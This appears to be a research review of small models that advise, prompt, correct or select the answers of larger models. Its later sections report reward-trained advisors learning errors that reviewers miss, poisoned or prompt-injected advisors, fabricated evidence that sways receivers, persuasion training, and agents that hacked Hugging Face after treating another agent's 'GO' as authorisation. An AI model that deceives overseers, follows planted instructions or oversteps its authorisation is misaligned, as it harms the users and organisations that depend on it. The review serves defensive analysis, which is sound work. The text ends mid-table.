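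Sayana and colleagues had fewer than 50 test problems for this task. They also report that success on simulated retail jobs rose from 73.9% to 91.3%. Those percentages would fit a test set of 23 jobs, and the gain would then be four jobs.

A small model trained to prompt a particular receiver can write better prompts for it than more capable models do. In *RLPE*, Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to write one reusable prompt after reading ten of the receiver's attempts at a task, each marked right or wrong. The receiver was gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model. On Enigmata, a collection of puzzles, the trained model's prompts raised the receiver's accuracy from about 35% to 51.6%. Prompts by two frontier models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, raised it to 44.8% and 41.4%.

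The two frontier models were almost certainly better at the puzzles, but unlike the trained model, they had not written thousands of prompts for gpt-oss-20b and received a score for each. On PlanBench, which involves stacking blocks, Claude Opus 5 wrote better prompts than the trained model (58.1% against 46.6%). GEPA, a search program that repeatedly revises a prompt based on its failures, did much better than the trained model on a logic test that the trained model had not trained on (65.5% against 54.4%). GEPA used a frontier model to write its revisions and validation data to choose its final prompt.

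Users may be able to get some of the gain reported in *RLPE* by raising the model's reasoning setting. Singhal and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b at its lowest setting and chose tests on which a higher setting raised accuracy a lot. One of their trained prompts tells the model not to guess and to give every intermediate step.

All of this knowledge comes from training, and an untrained advisor can hurt the larger model's performance. On the tax questions, advice from an untrained advisor lowered GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy from 64.8% to 52.0%. On the coding test, an untrained advisor cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's steps to 13.7, but the share of faults resolved fell from 61.2% to 52.6%. Irrelevant advice seems less dangerous. When Asawa and colleagues attached an advisor trained on review length to receivers working on mathematics, accuracy did not fall. A note about word counts is easier to disregard in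 a calculation than a plausible comment on the wrong line of a tax return.

### Which part of the system does the work

Asawa and colleagues measured how much is lost when the larger model's weights are out of reach. For Kalamang, they paired a 3-billion-parameter advisor with Qwen2.5 7B as the receiver. They chose this receiver because its weights are open, so it could also be trained directly. Advice raised its score from 31.17 to 38.98. Direct training, with the same method and number of passes, raised it to 42.38. Advice thus achieved about 70% of the gain from direct training, and both scores were still rising when training stopped.

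A 7-billion-parameter model trained to translate Kalamang scored 42.38 on its own, far above GPT-4o mini's unaided 33.1. GPT-4o mini scored 45.8 with a trained advisor, so a small model working alone could achieve most of that improvement, and the larger model added about three points. Before it builds an advisor, the firm should train the same small model to answer the returns itself and measure how well it does.

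*Prompt-R1* includes a test of this kind. A small model, apparently Qwen3 4B, questions GPT-4o mini over several turns and then writes the final answer itself. This differs from advice, where the larger model writes the final answer. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers on two mathematics sets (GSM8K and DAPO) and four sets of factual questions.

| Test | Small model without GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o mini alone | GPT-4o mini, asked to reason in steps | Both together |
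|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.3 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 97.7 |
| DAPO | 25.0 | 18.8 | 20.3 | 26.6 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 41.4 | 33.6 | 43.8 | 48.4 |
| HotpotQA | 21.9 | 33.6 | 43.0 | 44.5 |
| PopQA | 8.6 | 25.8 | 28.1 | 28.1 |
| TriviaQA | 39.8 | 63.3 | 67.2 | 70.3 |

In mathematics, the small model did nearly all the problem-solving and was already better than the model it was supposed to steer. On the factual questions, it relied on GPT-4o mini's knowledge. But adding one sentence that asked GPT-4o mini to reason in steps gave most of the same benefit on HotpotQA and all of it on PopQA. The scores are all multiples of 1/128, so each set probably had 128 questions, and the 1.5-point difference on HotpotQA would be two questions. Liu and colleagues also tested their small model with six other receivers, including GPT-5, and found smaller gains where the receiver already did well.

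A small model can also design the procedure a larger model follows, rather than advise it on each question. Nie, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-for-Strong*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python programs that call a stronger model. A program might have the larger model translate a problem into English and write several pieces of code to solve it, then take the answer that most of them produce. The small model sees the program's accuracy and some of its errors, then revises it, usually over ten rounds. In training, it earned a full reward for beating all its earlier programs and half a reward for beating only the last one.

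With GPT-4o mini as the stronger model, these programs scored 45.9% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that the small model had not trained on. GPT-4o mini scored 37.4% with five worked examples in its prompt. The best rival system, in which the larger GPT-4o designed the programs, scored 42.0%. Nie and colleagues' system scored 39.8% without reward training, so most of the improvement on GPQA came from training.

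The most striking gain, from 43.0% to 76.6%, was on GSM Hard, which consists of school word problems with large numbers. The programs could run code, so much of that gain may have come from using Python for the arithmetic instead of the larger model. The small model had to find the idea of using code only once, after which the larger model and the Python interpreter could answer the questions without it.

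### Hints learned from a teacher

Earlier prompt-writing models first learned from examples of good prompts. According to Asawa and colleagues, Black-Box Prompt Optimization trains a model to rewrite users' requests by imitating an expert's rewrites. In *Guiding Large Language Models via Directional Stimulus Prompting*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2023) took their first examples from the correct answers. For news summaries, they extracted keywords from the reference summary and trained a T5 model, with at most 750 million parameters, to predict such keywords from the article. They then trained it further by rewarding keywords that led ChatGPT to write a summary closer to the reference.

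The effect depended on how much the hint revealed about the desired answer. Keywords raised ChatGPT's summary scores by only one or two points. In a dialogue test, the hints specified what the expected reply should do, such as ask for or give a particular detail. After training on 80 dialogues, the small model raised ChatGPT's combined score by up to 41.4%. ChatGPT could already write fluent replies but lacked information about which kind the dataset's scoring rewarded, and a very small model could learn this.

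In *Matryoshka* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024), a small model first learns to copy guidance written by GPT-4, such as a list of subproblems or a summary of a user's history. It then produces several pieces of guidance for each task and sorts them by whether the larger model succeeded. Direct preference optimisation, a training method that works on pairs, makes the successful guidance more likely relative to the failed guidance. The average improvement was 3.19% in reasoning, 7.46% in planning and 5.82% in personalisation. The abstract of the NeurIPS version, *Matryoshka Pilot* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025), repeats the claim of improvement without these averages.

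If a small model is first trained to imitate GPT-4's guidance, it is harder to tell what the small model itself contributes, because part of the gain may come from GPT-4's knowledge. Customers can still benefit from getting that knowledge more cheaply, but the gain is weaker evidence that a small model can contribute useful guidance of its own to a larger one.

### How much larger the receivers were

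Most of the commercial receivers have no published size, so we can only assume that they are much larger than their advisors, though that is probably safe for GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro. Asawa and colleagues' results, whose newest receiver dates from December 2025, are the best evidence that small open models can improve frontier models by advising them on each question. Li, Peng and colleagues' T5 models were probably the smallest relative to their receiver, but that receiver, the 2023 ChatGPT, was far weaker than today's models. Sayana and colleagues don't give the size difference between Flash-Lite and Flash, which belong to the same family.

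*RLPE* offers a clearer comparison because some of its receivers are open. Singhal and colleagues used the prompt-writer they had trained on Enigmata with gpt-oss-20b to write ten prompts for each of five other models. The changes are in percentage points, averaged over the ten prompts.

| Receiver | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b (used in training) | +16.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +12.3 |
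| GPT-5 nano | +1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | −2.7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | −3.4 |

A model with 9 billion parameters thus substantially helped one about 13 times its size. But the two gpt-oss models are closely related, and outside that family the average effect was slightly positive in one case and negative in three. This suggests that a model's unfamiliarity was a bigger obstacle than its size. Sayana and colleagues saw a milder form of this, since the prompts that added 28 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash added only 7.5 for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asawa and colleagues' advisors, by contrast, helped every new model with a reported result, including models from other vendors. Their notes dealt with a particular sentence, reader or fault, whereas a general prompt about how to reason may help one model and hinder another.

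When the vendor replaces the receiver, the firm can test ten reusable prompts on past returns and keep the best, or discard them all if none beats the receiver alone. For GPT-5 nano, the best of ten prompts gained 8.5 points, but Singhal and colleagues picked it by its score on the test questions themselves, which inflates the gain. If an advisor writes a new note for every return, the firm cannot check each note in advance.

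## Small models that correct or select the larger model's answers

Unlike an advisor, even one that comments on a draft, a corrector or selector does not need the larger model to follow advice, but it does have to judge a finished text. An advisor can remind the larger model to look for foreign income without knowing how much tax is due. A selector has to rank an answer that treats the income correctly above one that doesn't, and a corrector has to write the correct treatment itself.

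### Training a corrector

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Aligner*, trained correctors with 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They applied each one, without retraining, to the same 11 models, from open models with 7 billion parameters to GPT-4 and Claude 2.

For training data, they collected about 27,000 questions and had open models answer them. GPT-4, Llama 2 70B Chat and paid annotators then revised the answers to make them more helpful, harmless and honest, and left an answer alone if it was already good enough. The result was about 50,000 triples of a question *x*, an answer *y* and a corrected answer *c*. Training minimises the average of

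−log μ(*c*|*y*, *x*),

where μ is the probability that the corrector writes *c* after reading the question and the first answer. This is ordinary fine-tuning with the first answer added to the prompt.

The formula also shows why the method needs no access to the larger model. The two models could arrive at *c* from many first answers, so the probability of arriving there through *y* alone is a lower bound on the total. This lower bound is μ(*c*|*y*, *x*) times the larger model's probability of writing *y*. Training the corrector can't change the second factor, so the loss leaves it out.

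Ji and colleagues first trained the corrector to copy, using examples in which the "correction" was the original answer, and then trained it to correct. This warm-up worked best with 10,000 to 50,000 examples. They also found a direction in the corrector's internal activations that they could strengthen or weaken to move it between near-copying and heavy rewriting. The firm could use such a control because it would have the corrector's weights, though not the receiver's.

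The table gives the gains from the 7-billion corrector, in per cent.

| Test | Average of 11 models | GPT-4 | Llama 2 70B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy in conversation | 82.5 | 27.7 | 95.0 |
| Dialogue summaries | 55.2 | 6.2 | 70.1 |
| BeaverTails, helpfulness | 27.6 | 18.6 | 5.2 |
| BeaverTails, harmlessness | 21.2 | 25.8 | 2.4 |
| HarmfulQA, helpfulness | 16.1 | 16.3 | −6.6 |
| HarmfulQA, harmlessness | 26.4 | 28.0 | 4.1 |
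| TruthfulQA, reliability | 4.0 | −1.2 | 9.1 |

BeaverTails and HarmfulQA consist of questions that invite harmful answers, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. For helpfulness and harmlessness, judges compared each answer with its correction. The gain is the number of corrections judged better minus the number judged worse, divided by all comparisons, including ties. A gain of 20% could mean that the corrector improved 25% of answers and worsened 5%, or improved 55% and worsened 35%.

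This corrector's average gain in helpfulness is 68.9% in the abstract but 21.9% in the results section. The 68.9% matches the average for empathy and summaries, while the 21.9% matches the average for the two sets of harmful questions. The harmlessness figure is 23.8% in both places.

The corrector's size mattered less for harmlessness than for other qualities. The 2-billion-parameter corrector raised the harmlessness of GPT-4's answers by 28.6% and 29.2% on the two sets, more than the 13-billion-parameter one did (25.1% and 20.1%). But the larger corrector raised empathy by 42.6%, compared with 26.0% for the smaller one.

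### Whether a small corrector spoils a strong answer

All three correctors lowered GPT-4's reliability on TruthfulQA, by 0.2% to 1.2%. With 817 questions, changes this small could be due to chance, but they give no sign that a small corrector can fix a strong model's factual errors. On MATH, the 7-billion-parameter corrector improved Llama 2 7B Chat's answers by 12.8% and GPT-4's by 0.11%. Ji and colleagues explain that the corrector tends to copy the original answer when a question is unlike its training data. Copying would leave both GPT-4's correct answers and its mistakes unchanged.

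In one printed example, the corrector made the answer worse. A user was proud of building a shelf from odd parts, and Llama 2 70B Chat replied with congratulations and an offer to help with any worries about stability. The 13-billion-parameter corrector copied the first three sentences, then added an assurance, without evidence, that the shelf would be sturdy. It ended with a rambling sentence of more than 60 words that barely makes sense. A similar unfounded assurance in a tax answer could cost the user money.

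The gains on commercial models may also come partly from longer answers. The correctors made GPT-4's answers about 60% longer on average and more than tripled the length of Claude 2's, which had been very short. Claude 2 also had the largest helpfulness gains of the three commercial models. People and language models often prefer longer answers. GPT-4, one of the judges, had also written some of the training corrections. Ji and colleagues checked a few results with human judges who did not know which answer was which, and their scores were similar. Stronger evidence of improvement comes from AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions that adjusts for length, where the 2-billion-parameter corrector raised GPT-4 Turbo's win rate from 55.0% to 58.3%.

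GPT-4's answers also improved when Ji and colleagues prompted the model to criticise and revise its own work. Helpfulness rose by 26.6%, compared with 17.5% with the 7-billion-parameter corrector. The corrector improved harmlessness more, by 26.9% compared with 15.3%.

In *Aligners*, Ngweta, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) offer a simple account that fits this pattern. They treat an answer as the sum of its content, which takes a lot of knowledge to produce, and its style, which takes much less. A small model can learn to adjust the style while the larger model supplies the content. In this sense, politeness and caution are mostly matters of style, while the right treatment of foreign income is a matter of content.

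Ngweta and colleagues added "inspectors" to avoid needless rewriting. These are small BERT classifiers that score each answer and pass it to a corrector only if the score is below 0.5. The correctors, which had at most about 3 billion parameters, worked more consistently with inspectors than when they rewrote every answer. An inspector would help the firm only if it could recognise a wrong tax answer, as a selector must.

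In a successor, *Stream Aligner* (2025), the larger model writes a sentence, the small model corrects it, and the larger model continues from the corrected text. This leaves more of the writing to the larger model and lets early corrections influence later reasoning. But the method again depends partly on how the larger model responds to the corrected text, and the vendor has to let customers supply the start of the model's answer.

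### Choosing among the larger model's own answers

In best-of-*n* sampling, the larger model answers the same question *n* times, a scorer rates the answers, and the user gets the one with the highest score. If each answer has a 0.2 probability of being good, the probability that at least one of 16 is good is 1 − 0.8^16, or about 0.97.

Even when the larger model's samples include a good answer, the small model that scores them still has to find it. Suppose 20% of the answers are good, and the scorer marks 90% of the good answers as good but also 10% of the bad ones. If the final answer is picked at random from those marked good, it will be good only 69% of the time, or 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08). Drawing more samples does not raise this figure.

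Selection changes the larger model's behaviour only moderately. Researchers have often measured the change by the KL divergence between the selected answers and the model's ordinary ones, and have given it as

log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*,

which is 1.84 for 16 samples. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that this is an upper bound. It is exact for a single sample, when both sides are zero, and nearly exact when the same answer is unlikely to appear twice among the *n* samples. If no answer has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2*n*(*n* − 1)δ. With 16 samples, the error is therefore below 0.01 if no answer has more than about one chance in 48,000.

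Long free-text answers usually meet that condition, but short verdicts don't. If a model outputs "allow" or "disallow" with equal probability and the scorer always scores "allow" higher, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula's value grows without limit.

A small divergence means the selected answers are still typical of the larger model, so it mostly keeps its general abilities. It also limits what selection can achieve, because choosing among *n* samples can make any particular answer at most *n* times as likely. If the larger model treats some return correctly once in 10,000 attempts, choosing among 16 attempts raises that to 0.16% at best. An advisor's note, by contrast, might supply the rule the model is missing and make the correct answer common.

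### Scorers that need only the receiver's text

Sun and colleagues use their adapter to guide an answer while the larger model writes it. The larger model proposes several versions of the next sentence, the adapter scores each partial answer, and the search continues from the best three. The adapter's score *g(x, y)* is meant to turn the larger model's distribution *p(y|x)* into one proportional to

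*p(y|x)* · *e*^*g(x, y)*.

Training raises the scores of good answers and lowers the scores of the system's other attempts. The good answers can come from the dataset or from candidates that GPT-4 selects. The adapter then helps sample the next round of answers, which gives it harder examples to learn from.

| System | StrategyQA | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo alone | 66.6 | 67.5 | 77.0 | 72.9 |
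| With adapter | 72.3 | 74.3 | 83.6 | 79.4 |
| Fine-tuned through the vendor | 76.9 | 69.9 | 95.0 | 79.0 |

The adapter figures are for the better-performing size, either 0.1 or 0.3 billion parameters. With an untrained adapter, StrategyQA accuracy fell below that of GPT-3.5 Turbo alone, so the gain depends on the adapter's scoring, not on the search alone. On GSM8K, the full search raised the cost per thousand questions from $1.22 to $12.46. A cheaper version, in which the adapter only chooses among complete answers, reached 71.1% accuracy for $3.10.

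Sun and colleagues also applied the adapter to two other models without retraining it. On GSM8K, it added only 0.12 points to davinci-002's score and 0.15 to Mixtral 8x7B's. On StrategyQA, it added 15.4 and 4.1 points, but that benchmark asks yes-or-no questions, and davinci-002 alone scored 44%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Much of davinci-002's improvement may have come from giving usable answers more often. The claim that the adapter is model-agnostic is therefore weakest in mathematics, the subject closest to the firm's calculations.

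Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Search*, get a scorer without training one. They take a small model that somebody has already tuned to follow human preferences, together with its untuned version, and score a text by

log π\*(*y*|*x*) − log π₀(*y*|*x*),

where π\* is the tuned model and π₀ the untuned one. Text that tuning made more likely gets a high score. The method needs token probabilities from the two small models, which the user runs, but only text from the large one. The large model writes several continuations of a fixed length, the small pair keeps the best, and the process repeats. If the continuation is long enough to hold the entire answer, this becomes best-of-*n*.

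With 7-billion-parameter pairs, the search raised the AlpacaEval win rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct from 16.0% to 20.1%, although the small models' own win rates were only about 10%. Llama 3 70B Instruct rose from 34.4% to 37.9%. Choosing among complete answers helped much less, if at all. Zhou, Liu and colleagues restarted the black-box model every 100 tokens, which was easy because the model was an older type that continues whatever text it receives. They left open whether the method works on tasks that have a correct answer rather than depend on preference.

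All of these larger models are years behind the current ones, so the gains show what selection could do in 2024. For a current model, evidence about whether weaker models can recognise its mistakes is more important.

### Recognising a stronger model's mistakes

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Multiplying two primes confirms that they are the factors of a large number, even if finding them took a long computation. But errors in written reasoning are not always so easy to spot. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, along with GPT-4o, check each other's answers in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning without seeing the correct answers.

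Checkers were better at approving correct answers when the problem was easy, and they had more trouble catching errors in answers from stronger models. Qwen2.5 7B could sometimes replace GPT-4o as the checker with little loss, but mainly when the answering model was strong or the problems were very easy or very hard. In those cases, neither checker improved the results much.

*Hard2Verify* (2025) found the same pattern in difficult, open-ended mathematics. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 checked solutions step by step, and all three found errors more easily in Claude Sonnet 4's solutions than in those of the two stronger models. Claude Sonnet 4 marked nearly everything correct and could not identify the stronger models' errors. An open 7-billion-parameter model would probably do worse on such problems, though training on the firm's past returns might teach it to recognize the specific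 errors that matter there.

Combining several weak checkers selects right answers more often than majority vote does, but it still misses some that the model generates. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) fits curves to an 8-billion-parameter model's results on college-level questions. As the number of samples grows, the chance that they include a right answer levels off near 99%. The accuracy of the answer that the combined checkers select levels off near 84%, compared with about 72% for majority vote, which takes the most common final answer.

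A good scorer is most useful when right answers are in the minority, since majority vote then picks a wrong one. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) tested this on Countdown, a puzzle where the solver combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Among questions with both right and wrong answers in 32 samples, majority vote chose wrongly 24.7% of the time and a trained verifier 3.1%. But a Countdown answer can be checked with arithmetic alone, while checking a tax answer may require knowing a rule that isn't stated in it.

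### Rejecting an answer and trying again

A scorer can also accept or reject each answer. Suppose 10% of the receiver's answers are bad, and the scorer rejects 90% of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones. The firm asks again until the scorer accepts an answer. Of every 1,000 answers, the scorer accepts 10 bad ones and 855 good ones, so about 1.2% of accepted answers are bad. The firm needs an average of 1.16 attempts per return.

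This calculation assumes that every return has the same 10% chance of a bad answer. Suppose instead that the receiver always gets 10% of returns wrong and the rest right. Asking again about one of those 10% produces another bad answer, and eventually the scorer accepts one. The final error rate is 10%, as if there were no scorer. Real receivers are somewhere between these two cases, but they are likely to repeat the same mistake on a return with an unusual kind of income.

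Limiting the number of attempts greatly reduces this problem. If the firm sends a return to a human reviewer after three rejections, the scorer lets through 27% of the returns that the receiver always gets wrong, which leaves errors in 2.7% of all returns. The reviewer handles about 7% of all returns. These figures assume that the scorer judges each attempt independently, but a scorer that misses an error once may well miss it again. The figures also do not hold for inputs that an attacker has chosen, which is the case that proofs about filters address.

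*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) analyses a scorer that can pass cases to a more reliable checker straight away. If its scores are calibrated, meaning that answers scored 0.8 are right 80% of the time, the best policy is to accept answers above one threshold, reject those below a lower one and send the rest to the stronger checker. Calibration alone isn't enough, because a scorer that gives every answer 0.9 is perfectly calibrated if 90% of answers are right, but it can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

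### How choosing harder can make answers worse

A selector picks the answer with the highest score, which may be one that the scorer has misjudged. Suppose 20% of the receiver's answers are good, 79% are bad and score below the good ones, and 1% contain a polished error and score above all the others. Best-of-*n* then returns a good answer with probability 0.99^*n* − 0.79^*n*.

| Samples | Good answer selected |
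|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 4 | 57% |
| 14 | 83% |
| 64 | 53% |
| 256 | 8% |

The first few samples help because they are likely to include a good answer and unlikely to include a convincing error. After about 14, each extra sample does more harm than good. This scorer misjudges only one answer in a hundred, so it would do very well on an ordinary accuracy test.

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, prove a general version of this for systems that filter out unsafe answers and then choose the highest-scoring one left. If unsafe answers that pass the filter are increasingly over-represented among the very highest scores, the chance of selecting one approaches certainty as the number of samples grows. This can happen even when the average errors of the filter and the scorer are arbitrarily small. If a share ε of the samples is unsafe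 but passes the filter, about 1/ε samples can be enough to make selecting an unsafe answer likely.

The firm's accept-or-reject scheme could fail in this way. Taking the first accepted answer left 1.2% of answers bad. Using a second scorer to pick the most convincing of 16 accepted answers would raise the error rate to 17% if that scorer preferred bad answers. With 64 accepted answers, the rate would be over 50%.

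One protection is to limit how strongly the scores influence the choice. Wachi and colleagues show that if the final choice stays close to a random pick from the accepted answers, the risk has a bound that doesn't grow with the number of samples. The risk cannot fall to zero, because some accepted answers are still bad. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which relying more heavily on a flawed scorer must eventually lower true quality, and proposes tuning the strength of selection to stop near the point where quality peaks. The firm could look for its own peak by drawing 64 answers for each of several hundred past returns and plotting accuracy against the number of answers the scorer chooses from. Its reviewers would have to decide which answers were right, since the scorer's ratings would keep rising after accuracy began to fall.

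## When advice misleads, and how the receiver can tell

When the firm's advisor recommends allowing a deduction, the receiver sees the recommendation but not what produced it. A wrong recommendation can come from ignorance, from training on a faulty reward, or from an intention to mislead. The receiver may react the same way in all three cases, but the firm needs different checks to find each cause.

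### Ignorance, faulty rewards and deceit

An ignorant advisor has the objective its owner wanted but lacks the knowledge to achieve it, like the untrained advisor that lowered GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy on tax questions. Such an advisor's mistakes are not concentrated where nobody will notice them, so the firm can estimate how common they are by checking a random sample of notes.

Training on a faulty reward produces mistakes that tend to escape notice. Suppose (the figures are invented) that plain notes lead to right answers on 80% of returns, and the firm's reviewer catches 90% of the wrong answers. The reviewer then approves 82% of all answers. Polished, confident notes lead to right answers on only 70% of returns, but the reviewer catches just 40% of the wrong answers and so approves 88% of the total. If training on approval moves the advisor towards polished notes, the firm will record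 a six-point improvement while accuracy falls by ten points.

To measure this effect, an experimenter would need a fallible judge to supply the reward and a reliable one to assess the result. Asawa and colleagues and Singhal and colleagues scored answers against results they already knew, so their experiments avoided the problem. The firm could test for it by having a more thorough reviewer periodically recheck some of the approved answers during training. If the first reviewer's approval rate kept rising but the pass rate on the recheck did not, the advisor would be learning what the first reviewer misses.

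Someone can also manipulate an advisor into giving bad advice. An attacker might tamper with its training data, or a client might hide instructions in a document that the small model reads. The advisor may then write good notes on all ordinary tax returns and a bad one only where a false deduction is worth the most. A random sample of notes would probably miss the bad one, and the advisor's good record would make people less likely to question it.

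### What a bare wrong hint does

The simplest bad advice is a wrong answer with no argument behind it. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi et al., 2026) tested such advice on three commercial models, using 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Each question had an added line saying that a particular option was correct.

| Receiver | Wrong hints followed | Change in accuracy after wrong hints |
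|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | −65 points |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | −69 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | −74 points |

In another part of the study, the same models answered between 86% and 92% of these questions correctly without hints, so they mostly gave up answers they could have found alone. Right hints brought all three to 99% or 100%. Because right hints helped much less than wrong hints hurt, an advisor that sent these receivers bare answers would have to be right roughly 85% to 90% of the time to break even, which is about as often as the receivers were right without it.

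The hints named no source, and the models may have treated them as instructions from the user, which they are trained to follow. A note that the firm labels as a small model's advice might have less influence. Still, an opinion attributed to a dog swayed the small receivers that Guo and colleagues tested.

A reader could not reliably tell from the receiver's explanation whether a hint had misled it. ChatGPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint. Claude mentioned it in about half of the wrong-hint cases, but followed wrong hints more often than ChatGPT-5 did.

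Wrong hints usually do less damage when the receiver has to calculate an answer instead of picking a lettered option. *Unspoken Hints* (Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues, 2025) tested two older models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on problems with no answer options. Each hint was presented as either a professor's answer or restricted data, and some gave the answer as a sum to work out. On MATH-500, wrong hints lowered Gemini's accuracy by 5.4 points and raised GPT-4o's by 1.0. On the school problems in GSM-Hard, they lowered Gemini's accuracy by 23.1 points and GPT-4o's by 9.5.

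Some of these figures understate the harm, because Marioriyad and colleagues calculated accuracy only over answers in the required format. On AIME, a set of competition problems, Gemini gave 73 such answers to 100 problems without a hint, and 50 were right. When the prompt attributed a wrong number to a professor, Gemini gave 35 answers in the required format, and 22 were right. Accuracy therefore fell from 68% to 63% when calculated over those answers, but from 50% to 22% when calculated over all 100 problems.

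Models can also fail to check advice about method, which is closer to what the firm's advisor would write. In *AssistedDS*, Luo, Xian and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI models to write programs that predict a value, such as a song's popularity, from a table of data. The prompts included helpful hints, such as adding an informative column, and harmful ones, such as deleting a column that the prediction depends on. On the artificial datasets, o4-mini failed to filter out 60% of the harmful hints, and in the worst case GPT-4o mini followed all of them. Performance fell by as much as 30%. Indicating in the prompt which hints were helpful and which were harmful made only a limited difference.

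A data scientist would test such a hint by running the program with and without the column. These models had to write the whole program from a single prompt, so they could not run that test. The firm's receiver would also be unable to test its advice if it had to answer each return in one reply, with no way to look up a rule or rerun a calculation.

### Evidence written to convince

A note can give reasons as well as a verdict. *The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that even capable receivers did not see through bad reasons when these were hard to check. GPT-4.1 turned real news articles into false claims and drafted evidence for each one. In a second role, the same model looked for conflicts with well-known facts, and in a third it rewrote the evidence to remove them. Each receiver then rated its belief in the claim from 1 to 5.

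The scores below are GPT-5's for the most subtly distorted claims.

| What GPT-5 read with the claim | Belief in the false claim |
|---|---|
| No evidence | 1.94 |
| First draft of the evidence | 1.72 |
| Evidence after one round of revision | 3.57 |
| Evidence after three rounds | 3.91 |
| The same, with a warning by Qwen2.5 72B | 3.51 |
| The same, with a warning by GPT-5 | 3.37 |
| The same, with a warning by GPT-4.1 | 2.81 |

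The first draft made GPT-5 slightly more sceptical, but one round of revision reversed the effect. Wan and colleagues report that belief rose by an average of 93% across all receivers and by 119.6% for GPT-5, although percentages are hard to interpret on a scale that starts at 1. More reasoning did not help. Given the same claims and evidence, Qwen-turbo scored 4.05 with reasoning on and 3.36 with it off.

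Some of this movement is reasonable, because a reader who cannot check the facts should find a claim more credible if several apparently independent reports support it. The receivers' mistake was treating text from a single interested party as independent. In a test with 800 requests for advice, such as whether to get vaccinated, the fabricated evidence also changed 29% of GPT-5's suggestions, often from a cautious option to a riskier one.

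The revision process shows how a judge can come to rate a text more highly while its claim stays false. GPT-4.1 was instructed to mislead and its weights did not change, so a faulty reward was not the cause. But an advisor trained on a reviewer's approval would also get repeated feedback about which errors the reviewer notices.

For each warning in the table, another model described the apparent intention behind the evidence, and the receiver saw this description before the evidence. Belief fell by 8% to 41%, depending on the receiver and on which model wrote the warning. No warning in the table returned GPT-5's belief to its original 1.94. GPT-4.1 wrote the most effective warnings, but it had also written the evidence, and the firm can't count on having the attacker's model to write its warnings. All of these claims were false, so a warning that lowered belief in everything would have scored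 just as well.

The firm might do better to require every note to cite a numbered rule or a line of the return as its reason. A program could then look up each citation and discard notes whose sources did not exist. This would stop invented evidence, but not a real rule applied to the wrong case.

### Small models trained to persuade

GPT-4.1 is not a small model, so its skill at inventing evidence shows little about what a 7-billion-parameter advisor could do. Cheng and You trained a smaller one, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, to change a receiver's opinion on debating topics. They rewarded it for how far the receiver's stance moved on a seven-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support", regardless of whether the claim was true.

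Before training, three rounds of argument moved Llama 3.1 8B by an average of 0.21 points. After training on about 2,700 examples, the gain was 0.38. Training with PPO gave the same average as training with GRPO, the method Asawa and colleagues used. The trained model came close to the untrained Llama 3.3 70B, which gained 0.44, but remained far behind DeepSeek-R1, which gained 1.27. With only one message, the trained model moved the receiver by 0.03.

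The small model also became more persuasive to receivers that were not used in its training. With PPO training, its three-round gain rose from 1.34 to 1.67 with Mistral 7B and from 0.80 to 0.86 with Qwen2.5 7B, so the improvement did not come only from exploiting a quirk of one receiver. But every receiver in the training tests had 7 or 8 billion parameters, less than three times the persuader's size, and the results don't show how a much larger receiver would respond. Opinions on debating topics may also be easier to shift than answers to questions with a right answer.

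An advisor may not need to be very eloquent, though. Each medical hint was one sentence with no argument, and the commercial models still followed most of them.

### Six receivers and an advisor that knew the answer

In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. One agent had reasoned that it should not attack an outside company, but it went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on an improvised message board, which it treated as authorisation. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) started from this incident to design a controlled test of vigilance. Their receivers are agents that take steps in a task as well as answering questions.

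The test had three tasks. In Web Navigation, the agent had to follow links between websites to find a safe download of a video game, and some sites carried viruses. In Online Commerce, it had to choose the best of four listings for an item while avoiding a scam. In Code Merging, it had to pick one of four proposed changes to a program, only one of which repaired a security flaw. The websites, listings and scams were real. Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated the code, and the agents could not run it.

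GPT-5 acted as the advisor and sent a message at every step. Robinson and colleagues told it the right choice each time and asked it either to recommend that choice or to steer the agent away from it. They told the agent only that the suggestions came from an external advisor. In one car sale, the malicious advisor praised a 1969 convertible for costing half as much as the others, while the benevolent advisor cited the same low price as a reason for caution.

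The figures are percentages of tasks solved, averaged over six models: Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 4.8.

| Task | Cases | No advice | Malicious advice | Benevolent advice |
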